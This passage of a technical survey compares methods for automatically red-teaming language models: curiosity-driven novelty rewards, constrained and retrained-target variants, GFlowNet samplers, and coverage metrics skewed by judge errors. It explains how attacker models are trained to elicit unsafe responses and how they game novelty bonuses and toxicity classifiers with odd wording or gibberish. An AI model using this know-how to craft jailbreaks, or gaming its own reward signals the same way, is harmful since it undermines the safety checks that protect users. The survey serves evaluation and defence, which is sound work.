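- **Word novelty.** B_words is minus the self-BLEU score of the prompt against all earlier prompts, added up over word sequences of several lengths.
- **Embedding novelty.** B_meaning is minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of the earlier prompts. The printed formula adds up the similarities, but Hong and colleagues describe the term as bounded, which requires an average.

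Both novelty terms had a weight of 1.0. The entropy term cannot replace them because it does not depend on past attacks. It rewards an attacker for picking at random from ten old attacks, whereas the novelty terms give little reward for attacks already in the attacker's history.

In a simplified case with a single novelty term, the attacker's reward is the success score minus the novelty weight times the prompt's similarity to earlier prompts. Suppose a repeated attack scores 0.9 for success and has a similarity of 0.95, while a new attack scores 0.6 and has a similarity of 0.2. The new attack earns the higher reward when the novelty weight is above 0.4.

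| Novelty weight | Repeated attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

At a weight of 0.5, the repeat earns 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.425 and the new attack earns 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so training favours the new attack. The two rewards are equal at a weight of 0.4, and any lower weight favours the repeat. As the attacker reuses the new attack, its similarity rises and its reward falls. At a similarity of 0.35 it also earns 0.425, and the attacker can gain by finding a different attack.

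### Results on the models of 2023

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. Their targets were another GPT-2, a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, Dolly-v2-7B and Llama 2-chat 7B. All are now obsolete, and only Llama 2-chat had extensive safety training, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

They compared their method with four others. In the first, they trained the attacker only for success, with the usual penalty for straying from ordinary language. In the second, they added a reward for drawing varied responses from the target. In the other two, they did no training and asked the attacker for prompts that would provoke toxic responses, giving it examples in one case.

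In the first task, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, which the target then continued. The curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as the other trained attackers, and its successful prompts were more varied in both wording and embeddings. In the second task, the attacker wrote instructions or questions for Dolly and the instruction-following GPT-2. The curiosity-driven attacker drew more toxic responses than the other methods, and its prompts were again more varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped in this task because effective prompts were harder to find.

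The attacker rewarded for varied responses often repeated its prompts. A model can respond to the same prompt in many ways, so an attacker can earn that reward without changing the prompt.

Hong and colleagues also checked, in the film-review task, whether simpler changes would work as well:

- No setting of the KL penalty matched the curiosity-driven attacker in both success and variety.
- Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's word choices more random, from 0.7 to 2.0 increased variety but left it well short of the curiosity-driven attacker's.
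- The entropy term alone slightly improved success and embedding variety but not variety of wording.
- Adding the word and embedding terms increased variety further, and the combination of all three was the most varied.

The weak effect of entropy agrees with what Bullwinkel and colleagues later found with a much larger attacker.

These scores cover every prompt that the attacker wrote during training, about 100,000 in the first task and 40,000 in the second. Hong and colleagues kept the prompts whose responses passed a toxicity threshold and measured variety in random samples of 100. Tava measured the variety of an attacker's output at particular points in training, so the two sets of results are not comparable. A curiosity-driven attacker could write a narrow range of prompts at any one time and still cover a wide range over the whole run. The novelty reward also pushes it away from attacks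 that worked earlier, so a tester who kept only the final attacker, and not the log of everything it wrote, could lose most of what the search had found.

The result against Llama 2-chat is the weakest. The attacker found 196 prompts whose responses a classifier labelled toxic, although the model had produced no toxic responses in its developer's test with that classifier. The classifier gave the four responses printed in the main text toxicity probabilities of 51 to 94 per cent, but none of them is toxic in any ordinary sense. In each one, the model replies that the question makes no sense or describes something impossible, as its system prompt had instructed it to do with incoherent questions. One response, for example, denies that college football is a real activity.

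In a small pilot, 16 people spent five minutes each trying to provoke the same model, and the classifier scored none of their 100 attempts above 50 per cent. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that automated red-teaming is strong. It could equally mean that the automated attacker had thousands of chances to learn the classifier's mistakes, while the human testers were trying to get responses that a person would call toxic.

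### Making success a requirement

A fixed novelty weight is hard to choose. If it is too low, the attacker repeats itself, and if it is too high, the attacker writes new prompts that don't work. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the best weight can depend on the model and the task. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by making success a constraint. The attacker maximises novelty, with the usual entropy and KL terms, while keeping the average unsafety score above one threshold and the average amount of gibberish below another.

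The program enforces each limit with a weight that changes during training. While the average unsafety score is too low, the weight on success rises, which pushes the attacker towards prompts that work. Once the score is high enough, the weight falls and the attacker is freer to seek novelty. If the weight reaches zero, a prompt that scores 0.96 earns no more for success than one that scores 0.83. Zhao and colleagues think this is appropriate because a classifier's score often reflects its confidence, and people might consider the lower-scoring attack more harmful.

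The threshold also lets a tester decide roughly how successful the attacks should be. However, it applies to the average score, so it does not guarantee that any particular prompt works. An attacker could meet a threshold of 0.7 with prompts that all score 0.7, or with 70 per cent of prompts scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0.

The second change concerns the embedding term. Zhao and colleagues point out that when the history is long, new prompts barely change an average taken over all of it. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and finds an odd one whose average similarity to them is 0.1. After it has written 100 copies of that prompt, the average similarity is only (10,000 × 0.1 + 100) / 10,100, or about 0.11, so the next copy gets almost the same novelty score as the first.

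*DiveR-CT* compares each prompt only with its k nearest neighbours in the history, much as novelty search does with a robot's final position. If k is 10, once the history holds ten copies of a prompt, all its nearest neighbours are copies, so their average similarity to it is 1 and the prompt no longer counts as novel.

Zhao and colleagues report that this attacker found more varied attacks than the curiosity-driven one at a range of success rates and was less prone to exploit the judge's errors. Targets trained on its attacks also became more resistant. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate fell drastically, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its fixed weights. But they kept the weights Hong and colleagues had used on other targets. The result shows the advantage of weights that adjust automatically, but not how well the curiosity-driven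 attacker would have done with weights tuned for those models.

### Retraining the target

*Active Attacks* reports that even reinforcement-learning methods designed to seek diversity often collapse, because an attacker that has found high-reward prompts has little incentive to explore elsewhere. It proposes periodically training the target to refuse the attacks found so far, so that those attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

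This seems to conflict with Tava's follow-up, in which the target also kept learning but the attacker's range of attacks still narrowed. The results may differ because Tava's target learned less thoroughly. Each target update took only about 12 training steps, and attacks that resembled earlier successes kept their advantage immediately afterwards. In the last four attacker updates, 57 to 65 per cent of the training attacks still succeeded. The old attacks still earned rewards, so training put little pressure on the attacker to abandon them. Tava notes that training the target more extensively might give a different result.

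Retraining the target also changes the model being tested. A failure that first appears after several rounds of retraining has been shown only in the latest version, so the tester has to run the attack on the original model to find out whether that model fails too.

### Separating goals from style

In the methods above, a single attacker has to find both a harm to seek and a way to obtain it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI separated these tasks in a 2024 paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They first generated a varied list of goals and then trained an attacker to reach whichever goal it was given. The goals can therefore differ widely even if the attacker would not have generated most of them itself.

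The reward has to depend on the assigned goal, because otherwise the attacker could pursue the easiest goal every time. The grid-trained attackers in the previous section had the same problem, which was solved by rewarding them for attacks that landed in the requested cell.

An attacker given varied goals could still use the same method for all of them, such as presenting each request as part of a crime novel. Beutel and colleagues therefore also reward attacks whose style differs from that of the attacker's earlier attempts. An ordinary embedding distance mixes topic and style, so two thrillers, one about fraud and the other about drugs, may be far apart mainly because of their subjects. An attacker working through a list of goals could then earn a novelty bonus each time its goal changed, without learning a second approach. A measure that ignores the goal would treat the two thrillers as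 repeats.

This is close to the strategy-level reward that Bullwinkel and colleagues call for, but it still depends on how well the measure separates style from subject. The list of goals also has the same limits as any taxonomy.

### Earning the bonus with odd wording

A novelty bonus rewards differences between texts, so an attacker can earn it with unusual wording that exposes no new failure, most simply by rewording an attack that already works. In Tava's follow-up, attacks on the same request shared few three-word sequences from the start, and this measure stayed within about 4 per cent of its initial value while the embedding spread fell by up to half. A bonus based only on such sequences would have kept rewarding the attacker throughout that fall, which suggests that word-based measures might do little to prevent rewording. Hong and colleagues add the embedding term partly for this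 reason, but embeddings also respond to length, subject and strangeness.

An attacker can also earn a novelty reward with a prompt that does not work at all. In the example above, a repeated attack earned −0.05 at a novelty weight of 1.0. A harmless string with a success score of 0 and a similarity of 0.02 would earn a higher reward, −0.02. Such strings are unlimited, like the empty space that novelty search could explore outside the open maze.

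Hong and colleagues guard against this with the KL term and, for prompts written as instructions, a penalty from a classifier that detects gibberish. They report that most of the resulting prompts were not gibberish. But readable prompts can still reveal little new. Against Dolly, the attacker sometimes wrote unfinished sentences, because Dolly tended to continue them instead of answering. Many such fragments may look novel while exposing the same weakness.

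In the paper's selected examples for Dolly, seven of the nine prompts from the success-only attacker were practically the same question. The nine from the curiosity-driven attacker were all different, but at least five were about sex. The novelty bonus had produced new requests, but mostly on a subject that the toxicity classifier was likely to flag.

*DiveR-CT* deals more directly with prompts that don't work. Its attacker must keep the average unsafety score above the threshold, so it cannot fill its output with prompts that are novel but harmless. The nearest-neighbour measure also stops it from earning the novelty bonus repeatedly for one strange prompt. But when the attacker meets both limits comfortably, most of its remaining reward comes from novelty. It then has a strong incentive to add odd wording to successful attacks, as long as the gibberish classifier accepts the result. The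 nearest-neighbour measure does not prevent this if the added wording differs each time.

Beutel and colleagues' method removes the bonus for merely changing the subject. An attacker can still earn that bonus by superficially changing its style, such as by using a different tone or narrator, if the measure counts that as a new approach. In the entropy experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, both automatic measures improved even though the attacker's strategy stayed essentially the same.

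None of these safeguards corrects a judge that mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one. A search for novelty may make such mistakes more common, because it leads the attacker towards unusual prompts and responses on which the judge has had little training. A second judge, or a person reading a sample of the successes, would have caught the problem with the Llama 2 responses. Reading the sample would also show how many strategies the attacker had found, which neither the success score nor the novelty bonus measures directly.

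## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

A novelty bonus depends on a good measure of difference and a well-chosen weight. Another approach drops the bonus and trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to that prompt's reward, rather than to maximise its average reward. Strong attacks then appear often, and weaker ones still appear sometimes. The technique comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which QDRT uses internally.

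### The target distribution

Let R(x) be the reward for prompt x, which has to be greater than zero. The attacker should write x with probability

p(x) = R(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, so their sum, Z, is 2.3. An attacker that maximises reward uses only the first, while a proportional sampler uses all three. Raising the rewards to a power before sampling controls how strongly the sampler favours the best attack.

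| Reward | Reward maximiser | Proportional | Fourth power | Tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 43% | 68% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 35% | 28% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 22% | 4% | 0.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to this than it looks. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, explain that when training combines a success score r(x) with a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal attacker also follows a distribution:

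p(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Here π_ref is again the attacker's starting model. In theory, such an attacker keeps some variety. But Hong and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.001, at which a prompt that scores 0.01 higher than an otherwise equal one should appear e^10, or about 22,000, times as often. Training can also fall short of the theoretical optimum, because most methods learn only from the attacker's latest prompts. Once the attacker stops writing one kind of attack, it gets no further evidence about that kind.

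### The trajectory-balance loss

Nobody can compute Z directly, because that would mean scoring every possible prompt. Malkin, Jain and colleagues found a way to learn it during training, which they described in *Trajectory balance* (2022). For each prompt, the attacker tries to reduce the loss

L(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Z is now an adjustable number that training updates along with the attacker. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, and Z has to equal the true sum because probabilities add up to 1.

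In the example above, suppose that Z has reached 2.3 and the attacker writes the attack with reward 0.8 half the time. The loss is (log(2.3 × 0.5 / 0.8))², or about 0.13. Training therefore lowers the probability of this attack towards 0.8 / 2.3, or about 0.35, even though it works.

A trajectory is the series of steps that builds the text one token at a time. Earlier GFlowNet losses compared neighbouring steps, so a high reward at the end was slow to influence the opening tokens. Trajectory balance covers the whole text at once, which speeds up learning but can make individual updates noisier.

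The loss also applies to prompts from any source, so the attacker can keep training on a buffer of old successes, including kinds of attack it has almost stopped generating.

### Why a rare failure stays rare

The sampler draws each prompt in proportion to its reward, so it draws from a family of similar attacks in proportion to the sum of their rewards. Suppose one family has 10,000 phrasings that each earn 0.8, and another has four that each earn 1.0. Their totals are 8,000 and 4, so the attacker draws from the smaller family about once in 2,000 prompts. A sample of 1,024 prompts has a 60 per cent chance of missing it. Raising the rewards to the fourth power only increases the smaller family's share to about one in 1,000. An archive with a cell for each family would store an attack from each.

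### A sampler followed by imitation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, brought GFlowNets to red-teaming. Their reward was

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

where s(x) is the judge's toxicity score, averaged geometrically over five responses, and p_ref(x) is the prompt's probability under the original attacker model. They set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, so the toxicity score enters at the tenth power. The other factor discourages gibberish, but it also penalises length. In one set of examples, three grammatical prompts all had toxicity scores near the maximum, yet the shortest earned more than 10^24 times the reward of either of the others.

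Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 as the attacker and first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful prompts. They then trained it with the trajectory-balance loss for 5,000 steps on batches of 128 prompts, about half of them new and half from the buffer. The program saved each new prompt that scored above 0.7 for toxicity and was probable enough as ordinary text.

Lee and colleagues then set the trained sampler aside and went back to the fine-tuned GPT-2, training it to imitate the saved prompts with equal weight on each. This took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the sampling stage.

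The sampler alone did well against targets with little safety training but poorly against the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that targets which refuse nearly everything leave it too little reward to learn from. The exponent β was also hard to set, because varying it made the sampler lose either much of its variety or much of its success. The imitation stage gave good results across the range.

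The final attacker therefore does not sample in proportion to reward, because a saved prompt that scored 0.71 counts as much as one that scored 1.0. The sampler's contribution is the collection of saved prompts, in which families with many phrasings still dominate.

Lee and colleagues tested five older open models: GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7B, Gemma-2B, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 10,000 prompts from each method. REINFORCE collapsed to a single prompt. The curiosity-driven attacker found working but less varied prompts for GPT-2 and Dolly, was moderately successful against Llama 3.1, and found nothing that worked against Gemma or Llama 2-chat. Against Llama 2-chat, the two-stage method saved 9,021 prompts, and its final attacker succeeded 63 per cent of the time with an average embedding distance of 0.68.

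They ran 1,024 prompts from each attacker trained against Gemma-2B on ten other models to see whether the attacks still worked. The table gives success rates for some of these models.

| Attacker | Gemma-2B (trained on) | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling stage only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 15% | 44% |
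| Both stages | 85% | 27% | 52% | 68% | 67% |

REINFORCE wrote almost the same prompt every time, so each of its rates is close to the result of a single trial. The curiosity-driven attacker had no attacks to transfer. These rows show the value of having many working attacks, but they do not separate the effect of variety from that of success.

An attacker trained against Llama 2-chat succeeded on GPT-4o with 65 per cent of its prompts, about the same rate as on Llama 2-chat. Similar rates on such different models may mean that many of the prompts were borderline requests that most models would answer.

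Sampling in proportion to reward does not protect against a bad judge. When Lee and colleagues trained the attacker with a hate-speech classifier as the judge, the attacker learned to write prompts that Llama 2-chat refused. The classifier scored four of these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues at the telecoms company Turkcell have since reused the method on a newer target. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes how they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker against Gemma 3 4B. Fine-tuning on examples alone gave an 8 per cent success rate, and adding both stages raised it to 79 per cent. The average similarity between prompts fell only from 0.62 to 0.54. Ozcam and colleagues acknowledge that this is high but think the toxicity of the responses makes up for it, which is not the case for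 a tester who wants coverage.

### Hardening the target after each round

*Active Attacks* found that the sampler could stay within one kind of request. In its examples, the GFlowNet's prompts differed in wording but were all about finding out where someone lives. The paper's remedy is to retrain the target.

1. Train the attacker against the current target and save the prompts that work.
2. Have the target write a refusal to every prompt saved so far, and fine-tune it on these refusals.
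3. Reset the attacker to its starting model and empty its replay buffer.
4. Repeat, by default for five rounds.
5. Train a fresh attacker to imitate the successful prompts from all rounds.

Without the reset, an attacker that has specialised in one kind of request might keep producing it. Pooling the data in the last step brings back the early attacks, which still work on the original target but no longer on the hardened one.

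The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and Llama Guard 2 as the judge, with four small open models as targets. Each reinforcement-learning method received the same number of reward queries. In one run, hardening added 1 hour 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training, or 6 per cent.

The later attacks worked on the original targets as well as the hardened ones. On average, 89 per cent of the final attacker's prompts succeeded against the original targets, compared with 97 per cent for the plain GFlowNet. The method therefore produced more varied attacks at a lower success rate.

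Its prompts fell into six of Llama Guard's 11 hazard categories, while the printed samples from each rival method fell into one. Six is a generous count, because the example for one category, specialised advice, was a question about how doctors treat tetanus, and the target gave an ordinary, harmless answer.

*Active Attacks* reports a 440-fold advantage over the plain GFlowNet as its headline result. After Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had learned to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks, 31.28 per cent of the new method's attacks still succeeded. When the model had instead learned to refuse the new method's attacks, 0.07 per cent of the GFlowNet's succeeded. That is about two of the 3,072 prompts from three runs, so a few more successes would have greatly reduced the ratio. The 31.28 per cent also has a large standard deviation, 26 points. The difference between the two rates is more convincing than the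 ratio, because the rates averaged 28 per cent and 0.2 per cent over the four target models.

Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds. The paper takes this as a sign that a few rounds are enough to cover the different kinds of attack, but it could also mean that this attacker was unable to find more, since five hazard categories were still missing from its examples. Hardening can also hide failures: if a target that learns to refuse one request starts refusing related ones, the attacker gets no reward for weaknesses that the original model still has.

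### Unstable training and noisy rewards

When the learned Z is wrong, it distorts every update, and the attacker may settle on a few high-reward prompts. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that in red-teaming, an earlier method with a learned Z failed to converge, while a version without it trained stably.

*Stable-GFlowNet* removes Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = (log[π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

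Z cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities because it appears in both. If one prompt earns 1.0 and another 0.5, the attacker only has to learn to write the first twice as often. When this loss is zero for every pair, the attacker samples in the same proportions as under trajectory balance.

Rewards are also noisy, so the method ignores a pair when the two log rewards differ by less than a threshold. At the reported setting of 0.5, it skips pairs whose rewards are within a factor of about 1.65 of each other. Skipping these pairs leaves the ideal distribution unchanged as long as the remaining comparisons link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts.

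The last change deals with gibberish, which judges sometimes give a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3. Lee and colleagues multiplied the reward by the probability of the whole prompt. *Stable-GFlowNet* instead uses only the seven least likely tokens and sets the reward to zero if their average log probability is too low, so a long but readable prompt no longer loses reward for its length.

In the main test, Rainbow Teaming's successes fell into about 33 groups. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the attacker and its instruction-tuned version as the target. Each method produced 1,024 prompts in each of three runs.

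| Method | Attack success rate | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only (PPO) | 92% | 3 |
| Curiosity-driven | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that its developers trained on other models. Nearly every successful attack it produced formed its own group, while Stable-GFlowNet had about seven successes per group. Stable-GFlowNet's lead therefore comes from combining moderate variety with a very high success rate. Both attackers covered seven risk categories, though most of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks concerned violent crime.

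Further experiments suggest that the gibberish rule did more than the new loss.

| Loss | Treatment of gibberish | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | None | 0 |
| Trajectory balance | Probability of the whole prompt | 14 |
| Trajectory balance | Least likely tokens | 67 |
| Pairwise | Least likely tokens | 108 |
| Pairwise, ignoring small differences | Least likely tokens | 121 |

With no protection, the attacker exploited the judge's scores for gibberish and found no real attacks. Changing the protection raised the number of groups almost fivefold, from 14 to 67, while the pairwise loss and the noise threshold together less than doubled it. Replacing Z with a simple average over the batch gave 106 groups, about as many as the pairwise loss alone. Bartoldson and colleagues had already used this kind of batch estimate. The pairwise form is still useful because the noise threshold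 compares pairs.

Stable-GFlowNet kept its advantage when ShieldGemma-9B judged the responses instead, with 107 groups to the plain GFlowNet's 15. Its attacks transferred less well to other models. Against Llama 3.2 3B, 15 per cent of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded, compared with 32 per cent of the GFlowNet's, though they formed 52 groups compared with six. Both success rates varied enormously between runs.

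### Proportional sampling compared with a novelty bonus

The objective in proportional sampling doesn't need the record of past prompts, similarity measure and weight that a novelty bonus requires, but the method does need an exponent, protection against gibberish and a way to handle the normalizing constant Z. In practice, implementations still measure similarity. Stable-GFlowNet follows Lee and colleagues in keeping near-copies out of the replay buffer, admitting only prompts with an embedding similarity below 0.4.

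Novelty bonuses and proportional sampling also tend to miss different failures. A novelty bonus lowers the reward for each new phrasing of an old attack, so a large family of similar attacks does not automatically dominate. But it can also steer the attacker away from a failure that differs from familiar prompts by only a small change in wording. Proportional sampling does not penalize that similarity, but it gives no extra reward for reaching a new family and seldom draws from a small one.

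The guarantee that the attacker samples prompts in proportion to their reward holds only if the loss is zero for every possible prompt, but Lee and colleagues' attacker wrote only about 320,000 new prompts during training. A failure very different from all of these would have had no effect on what the attacker learned.

Direct comparisons mostly favour proportional sampling. It found more working attacks than the curiosity-driven method in Lee and colleagues' tests on safety-trained models, and more groups of working attacks in the *Stable-GFlowNet* comparison. In the *Active Attacks* experiments, 39 per cent of the plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded on targets trained to refuse the curiosity-driven attacker's prompts, while 16 per cent of the curiosity-driven attacks succeeded on targets trained to refuse the GFlowNet's. But that 16 per cent came almost entirely from two of the four targets.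 The figures for one of them, Gemma 3 4B, imply that essentially every curiosity-driven prompt succeeded in one run out of three, so the curiosity bonus had led the attacker to at least one weakness that the GFlowNet had missed completely.

These comparisons all come from three papers that propose GFlowNet methods, and their baseline is the original curiosity objective with fixed weights. None of them tested Zhao and colleagues' version, which adjusts its weights automatically. The evidence therefore shows that proportional sampling beats an early form of the bonus, but not that it beats a well-tuned one. It is also not clearly the best way to cover a known list of risks and styles, since Wang and colleagues' grid-trained attackers filled more cells than a plain GFlowNet did.

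## Measuring how much a search has covered

After a search ends, a tester wants to know how much of the target the search covered. Researchers count filled cells in the archive, compare texts, or estimate how many kinds of failure the search has yet to find. All three approaches depend on the judge, and each can mislead.

### Filled cells and QD-score

Suppose a grid has four cells. Three hold elites that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the fourth is empty. Archive coverage is three out of four, or two out of four if the tester counts only cells whose elites score above 0.5. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' scores, 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8.

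Simple coverage counts a prompt that barely works the same as one that almost always does. The QD-score avoids this, but it combines the number of filled cells with their strength, so 18 cells that score 0.1 each would also total 1.8. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE had almost the same QD-score as the attacker trained only on labelled examples. But REINFORCE had filled fewer cells, and its elites were stronger, averaging about 0.72 compared with 0.55.

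Wang and colleagues also plot an archive profile, which shows how many elites score above each threshold. In the small grid above, 75 per cent of cells hold an elite that scores above zero, 50 per cent hold one above 0.5 and 25 per cent hold one above 0.85. The area under the curve of these shares is 0.45, which is the QD-score divided by the number of cells. The profile therefore includes the information in the QD-score and also shows whether a few strong attacks or many weak ones produced it. It also prevents researchers from picking whichever threshold favours their method.

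All these figures depend on how the designer drew the grid. If the designer splits slang into British and American, a search that already succeeds with one will probably succeed with the other, and its QD-score will rise although the target has no new weakness. Adding cells that no prompt can fill lowers coverage, as Mitra's length feature probably did. The figures also depend on how many prompts a search writes, because each one is another chance to fill a cell. Two searches are comparable only if they use the same grid, judge and number of prompts.

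### Variety in wording and meaning

Measures that compare texts, such as self-BLEU, need no grid. But self-BLEU is based on shared word sequences, so it can make different tests look alike. Suppose two 50-word attacks open with the same 40-word story and end with different requests, one about fraud and one about drugs. They share about 79 per cent of their sequences of one to four words, so they score as near-copies although they test different risks. Self-BLEU also makes paraphrases of the same request look different, because they share few word sequences.

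Self-BLEU also tends to rise as a set grows, because each added text is another place to find a matching sequence. In the JailbreakBench experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues, PAIR had a self-BLEU of 0.74 and Rainbow Teaming 0.51 when the same model wrote the attacks for both. But PAIR produced twice as many prompts, which may explain part of the difference if the scores cover all of them.

Mean embedding distance is less sensitive to paraphrase, but it is still affected by length, which explained part of the narrowing that Tava measured. Averaging over pairs can also hide duplication. Suppose a set contains 50 copies each of two unrelated attacks. About half of all pairs contain both attacks and have a distance of 1, and the rest have a distance of 0, so the average is about 0.5. A set of 100 different prompts, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, has almost the same average.

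The Vendi score is designed to tell such sets apart by estimating an effective number of distinct items. The tester builds a table K of the similarity between every pair of the n texts, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are numbers, none of them negative, that add up to 1. If the set consists of exact copies of a few unrelated texts, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the share of the set that each text makes up. Two texts with half the set each give a score of 2.

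| Invented set of 100 prompts | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, 100 copies | 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated attacks, 50 copies each | 0.51 | 2 |
| 100 prompts, all pairs at distance 0.5 | 0.50 | 19 |
| Ten unrelated attacks, 10 copies each | 0.91 | 10 |
| 20 unrelated attacks, five copies each | 0.96 | 20 |
| Ten unrelated attacks, one with 91 copies | 0.17 | 1.6 |

The Vendi score distinguishes the second set from the third, which the mean distance cannot do. It also doubles when the number of equally common attacks rises from 10 to 20, while the mean distance hardly changes. However, the last set scores only 1.6 despite containing 10 different attacks, because nine of them are rare. The low score is reasonable as a description of a typical sample, but a tester may care most about the rare attacks.

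The Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the mean distance, so it is also sensitive to the length and subject of the prompts. It can grow with the sample size, too. If all pairs are at a distance of 0.5, 100 prompts score 19 and 1,000 prompts score 63, even though the attacker is no better at producing varied prompts. Reported scores therefore need to include the sample size and the name of the embedding model.

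The same change can also look large on one measure and small on another. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed their similarity filter, self-BLEU nearly doubled, but BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, rose only from 0.74 to 0.83. A paper that reports only one of these measures gives readers little idea of how much variety was lost.

### How judge errors fill cells

A judge's mistakes affect coverage much more than they affect an attack success rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe responses. On a fixed set of prompts, this adds at most five percentage points to the success rate. In a search, however, a cell counts as failing if even one attempt there succeeds. If the judge wrongly flags a share e of safe responses and the search makes m independent attempts in a cell with no real failure, the chance of marking that cell as failing is

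1 − (1 − e)^m

Suppose a judge wrongly marks a safe response as a failure with probability e = 0.05, its errors are independent, and the search makes m = 20 attempts in each cell. A cell with no real failures then has a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, chance of being marked as failing. In a grid of 100 cells where ten have real failures, the judge would wrongly mark about 58 of the other 90 on average.

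| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |

Rainbow Teaming makes several hundred attempts per cell, so if the judge's verdicts during the search also decided which cells counted as covered, the judge would need to be extremely accurate. Real attempts are not independent, which can make the problem worse, because a search that finds a response the judge wrongly flags will treat it as a success and look for more like it.

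A judge's missed failures do less damage than its false alarms. If one in ten attempts in a cell really succeeds, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of finding a failure with a perfect judge and an 81 per cent chance with a judge that misses a fifth of them. Adding a second judge for only the final elites removes many false alarms, because it scores one response per cell instead of hundreds. It helps less if the two judges make the same mistakes.

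Measured coverage can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In Rainbow Teaming's results on JailbreakBench, the same prompts covered 7 per cent of behaviours according to the benchmark's own classifier and 41 per cent according to Llama Guard. Each behaviour had ten prompts with four responses each, which gave a classifier 40 chances to raise a false alarm. A classifier that wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent of responses would mark about 41 per cent of behaviours as broken even if the target never failed. Llama Guard may still have been right, since the benchmark's classifier might have missed real failures. People would have to read the disputed responses to find out which classifier was more accurate.

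In the cybersecurity experiment, the automatic success rate was 1.00 for all four targets, but human experts put it at 0.94 for Llama 2-chat 7B, 0.92 for CodeLlama 7B, and 0.80 for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B. The automatic scores did not show these differences between targets. The search had used the same kind of automatic judge to select its prompts, so the perfect scores partly reflect selection for prompts that satisfy that judge. The human figures come from one run per target and the automatic ones from three, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of up to 0.20.

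Samvelyan and colleagues also compared judges on 100 responses from their safety archives. Four members of the team labelled the responses without knowing which experiments they came from or how the automatic judges had scored them.

| Judge | Share of responses called unsafe | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 78% |
| People | 70% | 83% |

Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that both models are good substitutes for people, since they agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. But judging by the same figures, the rate of false alarms is high. Llama Guard disagreed with the average person on 22 responses and flagged seven more in total than that person did, so it must have flagged about 14.5 that the person considered safe and passed about 7.5 that the person considered unsafe. The average person called only 30 responses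 safe, so Llama Guard flagged nearly half of those, and GPT-4 flagged about a quarter. Even one person flagged about 28 per cent of the responses that another person called safe.

These rates are much higher than the 5 per cent in the example above, probably because the responses came from archives. A search discards most plain refusals and keeps the responses its judge scores as most harmful, which leaves many borderline cases. A judge's accuracy on ordinary test data can therefore be much higher than its accuracy on the responses a search finds.

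The judges seem to disagree more when the target is more cautious. When Llama 2-chat 7B had no system prompt, the success rates from GPT-4 and Llama Guard were three points apart. With the old system prompt, which stressed safety, the gap was 23 points, because Llama Guard's rate was still 74 per cent. As models become harder to break, the choice of judge may account for more of the reported coverage.

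### Estimating what the search has not found

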